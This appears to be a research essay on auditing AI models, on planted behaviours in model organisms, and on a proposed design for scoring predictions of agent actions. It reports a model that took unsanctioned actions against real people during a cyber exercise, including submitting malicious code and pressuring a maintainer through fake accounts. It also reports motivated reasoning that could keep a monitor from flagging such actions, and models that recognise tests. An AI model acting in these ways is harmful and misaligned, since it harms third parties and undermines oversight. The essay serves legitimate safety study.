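Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against confession was stronger, these tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

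Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the auditor failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A poor result can therefore be due to the observer as well as the tool, as with the shortcut hypothesis.

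Winning an auditing game differs from passing a prediction test. The auditor starts without a hypothesis, which makes the game harder, but it gets ten guesses and doesn't have to say when the behaviour will occur. An auditor that correctly guesses that a model favours Russia may still be unable to predict the model's answer to a particular question. In AuditBench, the agent also does the auditing rather than being audited, and the 14 behaviours it looks for concern what models write, not what they do with tools over a long run.

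### Planted behaviour may be too easy to find

Success in these games may also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. They usually train a finished model further on material about one narrow topic. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that this training leaves readable traces in the model's activations, even on unrelated text. As *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, researchers can average the difference between the trained and original models' activations, then amplify it while the model writes. The resulting text often reveals the planted behaviour. Mixing unrelated material into the training weakened the effect.

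A tool could therefore win an auditing game by detecting traces of the special training, without being able to find the cause of any decision. Behaviour that a model acquires during ordinary training may not leave such concentrated traces.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways. One was to mix it into the data from an original training stage, which is closer to how a model would pick up a habit naturally. They also adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given quirk about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to detect.

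Tools for reading activations still gave very different results on different versions. The versions with the quirk worked into the original data were often among the hardest to read, and a further 96 models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses were generally much harder. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool by testing it on two models that behave alike. There is no simple correction, because the ranking of the other training methods by difficulty varied with the quirk and the tool. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the differences may not hold for larger ones.

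*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the planted behaviour appears and whether the model remains about as capable as the kind of model they want to understand. According to the paper, the study of the 2025 game reported how often the behaviour occurred, but not the model's general chat ability or whether its reasoning and activations still looked natural.

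This may be why activation-reading tools that had succeeded in auditing games did not help observers in CHIVE, where nobody had planted the behaviour. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of planting.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*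 (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so one explanation of the attack is that the model took the maintainer for a simulated character in the exercise. This explanation predicts that the model would stop if it had evidence that the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. One stated that the accounts were never named in the task, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people. Mythos 5 then continued for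 up to 50 turns, while another model invented realistic tool results so that nothing reached the internet. The investigators ran 225 replays, 25 for each of nine different numbers of clarifications.

The clarifications did not reduce the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate is at least about 89%, with 95% confidence. The investigators then added a section telling the model that the accounts were real and out of scope and that it must not attack them. With that section, the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%).

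The explanation failed its test, at least in its simple form. Telling the model facts that implied it must stop had no effect, while a direct order stopped it most of the time. But the replays have limits. The investigators counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. The clarified summary still listed the malicious code among the model's possible next steps, so some of the persistence may have come from following its own notes. The model may also have read the clarification without accepting it.

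### What the models said about harm

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. Once the summaries included about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. An observer relying on these answers would have predicted that it would stop, but with all 16 clarifications, that prediction would have been wrong in every replay.

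Like Mythos 5, other models gave answers that did not match their conduct. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, but the mismatch was clear in only three models when the investigators asked just whether the maintainer was real. The main questions were about the maintainer and the task, and did not cover what the model would do next. A prediction test for agents should also ask the model to predict its next action, since a model might describe the harm correctly and also correctly predict that it would attack anyway.

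The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on this question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human developers keep such files. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

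The model's answers also changed during a run. The further an attack had gone, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. In 18 of 25 replays, a language-model judge found that the tool results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. So the explanation a model gives at the end of a run may differ from the one it would have given when it made the decision.

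Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a similar incident, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

In a wider test with 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. When they held back, Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. If these reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles should lead to more attacks by Mythos 5 but make little difference to Opus 5.

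Some models suspected that they were being tested, which makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. These newer models may have become safer, or only better at recognising tests. An observer who learned to predict them from such runs would not know whether those predictions hold in real use.

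### A design for agents

The AISI replays measured an agent's conduct under controlled changes, but nobody had to predict the results. CHIVE scored predictions, but agentic transcripts made up only about 9% of its main set of prompts, and it measured responses to a prompt instead of long runs. In one of its cases, a model made up a file name for a tool call because its instructions required "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The following design combines AISI's controlled replays with CHIVE's scored predictions.

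1. **Define an action.** It should be something anyone can recognise in the log, such as emailing a person other than the applicant.
2. **Choose a starting point.** The investigator saves the run just before the decision, as AISI did. Observers then have to predict one action, not the 50 steps that led to it.
3. **State one change.** For example, the instructions might now explicitly forbid contact with employers.
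4. **Collect forecasts.** Two observers of equal ability read the full transcript, and one of them also gets the explanation. Each forecasts how often the agent will take the action after the change.
5. **Rerun the agent.** The investigator runs it about 30 times with the change and 30 times without, and counts how often the action occurs.
6. **Score the forecasts.** Each observer's error is the squared distance from the measured rate:

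error = (forecast rate − measured rate)²

gain = average error without the explanation − average error with it

AISI's measurements can show how the scoring works, but the forecasts in this table are invented. The observer who is given an explanation believes the model's statement that an attack would harm real people.

| Change to the summary | Measured attack rate | Forecast from the transcript | Forecast with the explanation |
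|---|---|---|---|
| 16 clarifications | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | 12% | 30% | 5% |
| Average squared error | | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The gain is 0.06 − 0.41 = −0.35, so the explanation made the observer's forecast much worse. Counting correct guesses would not show how confident the observer was in the wrong prediction. Investigators should also check whether the observer is calibrated, meaning that actions forecast at 70% occur in about 70% of runs. This takes dozens of forecasts, because a single case can't show whether 70% was the right level of confidence.

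A third forecast, that the rate will stay the same as before the change, is a useful baseline. Investigators should also include similar numbers of changes that matter and changes that don't, and report separately on runs in which the agent suspected it was being tested.

### What the reruns would cost

Karvonen and colleagues report that a complete CHIVE investigation costs $1 to $2. Agents cost much more because they reread a growing record at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and notes. At each of 50 steps it writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,000 more from its tools. It then writes only 50,000 tokens but reads about 2.95 million. At the Claude Opus prices that Karvonen and colleagues quote, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written,

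cost of one run = 2.95 × $5 + 0.05 × $25 = $16

The next table gives the cost of testing 100 changes, each with its own set of runs before and after the change. The margin of error is for an action that occurs in about half of the runs.

| Reruns per condition | 95% margin on each rate | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 2,000 | $32,000 |
| 30 | ±18 points | 6,000 | $96,000 |
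| 100 | ±10 points | 20,000 | $320,000 |

Discounts for text that a model has already read could lower these costs considerably, and longer runs would raise them. A developer could afford such a test for an important model, but many outside auditors could not.

Investigators can save money if they only want to compare two observers. With n reruns, the expected error of a forecast is

(forecast − true rate)² + true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ n

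The second term comes from chance in the reruns. It is the same for both observers, so on average it cancels out when we subtract one error from the other. For the same number of runs, 600 changes with 5 reruns each will therefore usually give a better comparison than 100 changes with 30 each, if the investigator can think of 600 worthwhile changes. The investigator needs 30 or more reruns to make a claim about one particular change, such as that forbidding contact with employers stops the emails.

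### Why predict what could be rerun?

The hardest objection to answer is that this design is either unnecessary or impossible. If the bank can rerun its agent with a new instruction, it can count the emails and needs no explanation to predict them. Karvonen and colleagues concede this, writing that with access to the target model "one could simply run the counterfactual". But if the bank can't rerun the agent, nobody will know whether the prediction was right.

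They reply that success in cases that can be rerun is a proxy for success in cases that can't. People judge most experts this way. A bank might check a credit analyst's forecasts against old loans before relying on her judgement of new ones.

The reply assumes the two kinds of case are alike, but with agents they often differ. Investigators cannot repeat an attack on a real maintainer, so they must build an imitation, and the agent may recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it too often suspected it was in a simulation. The imitation was therefore least useful for one of the models most prone to attack in the wider test. Rare actions are another problem, since 30 reruns have only a 3% chance of showing something an agent does once in 1,000 runs.

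Explanations can still be useful where reruns are possible, because there are usually too many combinations of changes to test them all. AISI's 16 clarifications alone allow up to 65,536 combinations, and 25 replays of each would take about 1.6 million runs. The investigators sampled combinations at random. An explanation that correctly identified the few changes worth testing would save most of that work, and a prediction test measures how well an explanation does this.

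Some predictions can also be scored without reruns. An observer could forecast how many of next month's applications will lead the agent to email an employer, and the bank could then count how many did. This avoids the problem of artificial surroundings, since the runs are real. However, it cannot show what would have happened under different instructions, and it cannot be used to study actions that are too harmful to allow even once.

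The proxy argument also applies to claims about agents in system cards. For example, Anthropic's statement that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate relies on a tool that reads the model's internals. The more the tool has improved predictions in similar cases with known answers, the more reason readers have to trust the statement. Beside each case study, a developer could publish the tool's score on agent tasks that can be rerun, along with the score of an observer who had only the transcript.

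The developer could often test the claim about permissions by experiment. It could tell the agent that its permissions are real limits and count how often the agent still gets around them, then repeat the test with an explicit order not to get around them. If the model's view of what is legitimate drives its behaviour, telling it that the limits are real should be enough. With Mythos 5, facts of that kind made no difference, and only the order did.
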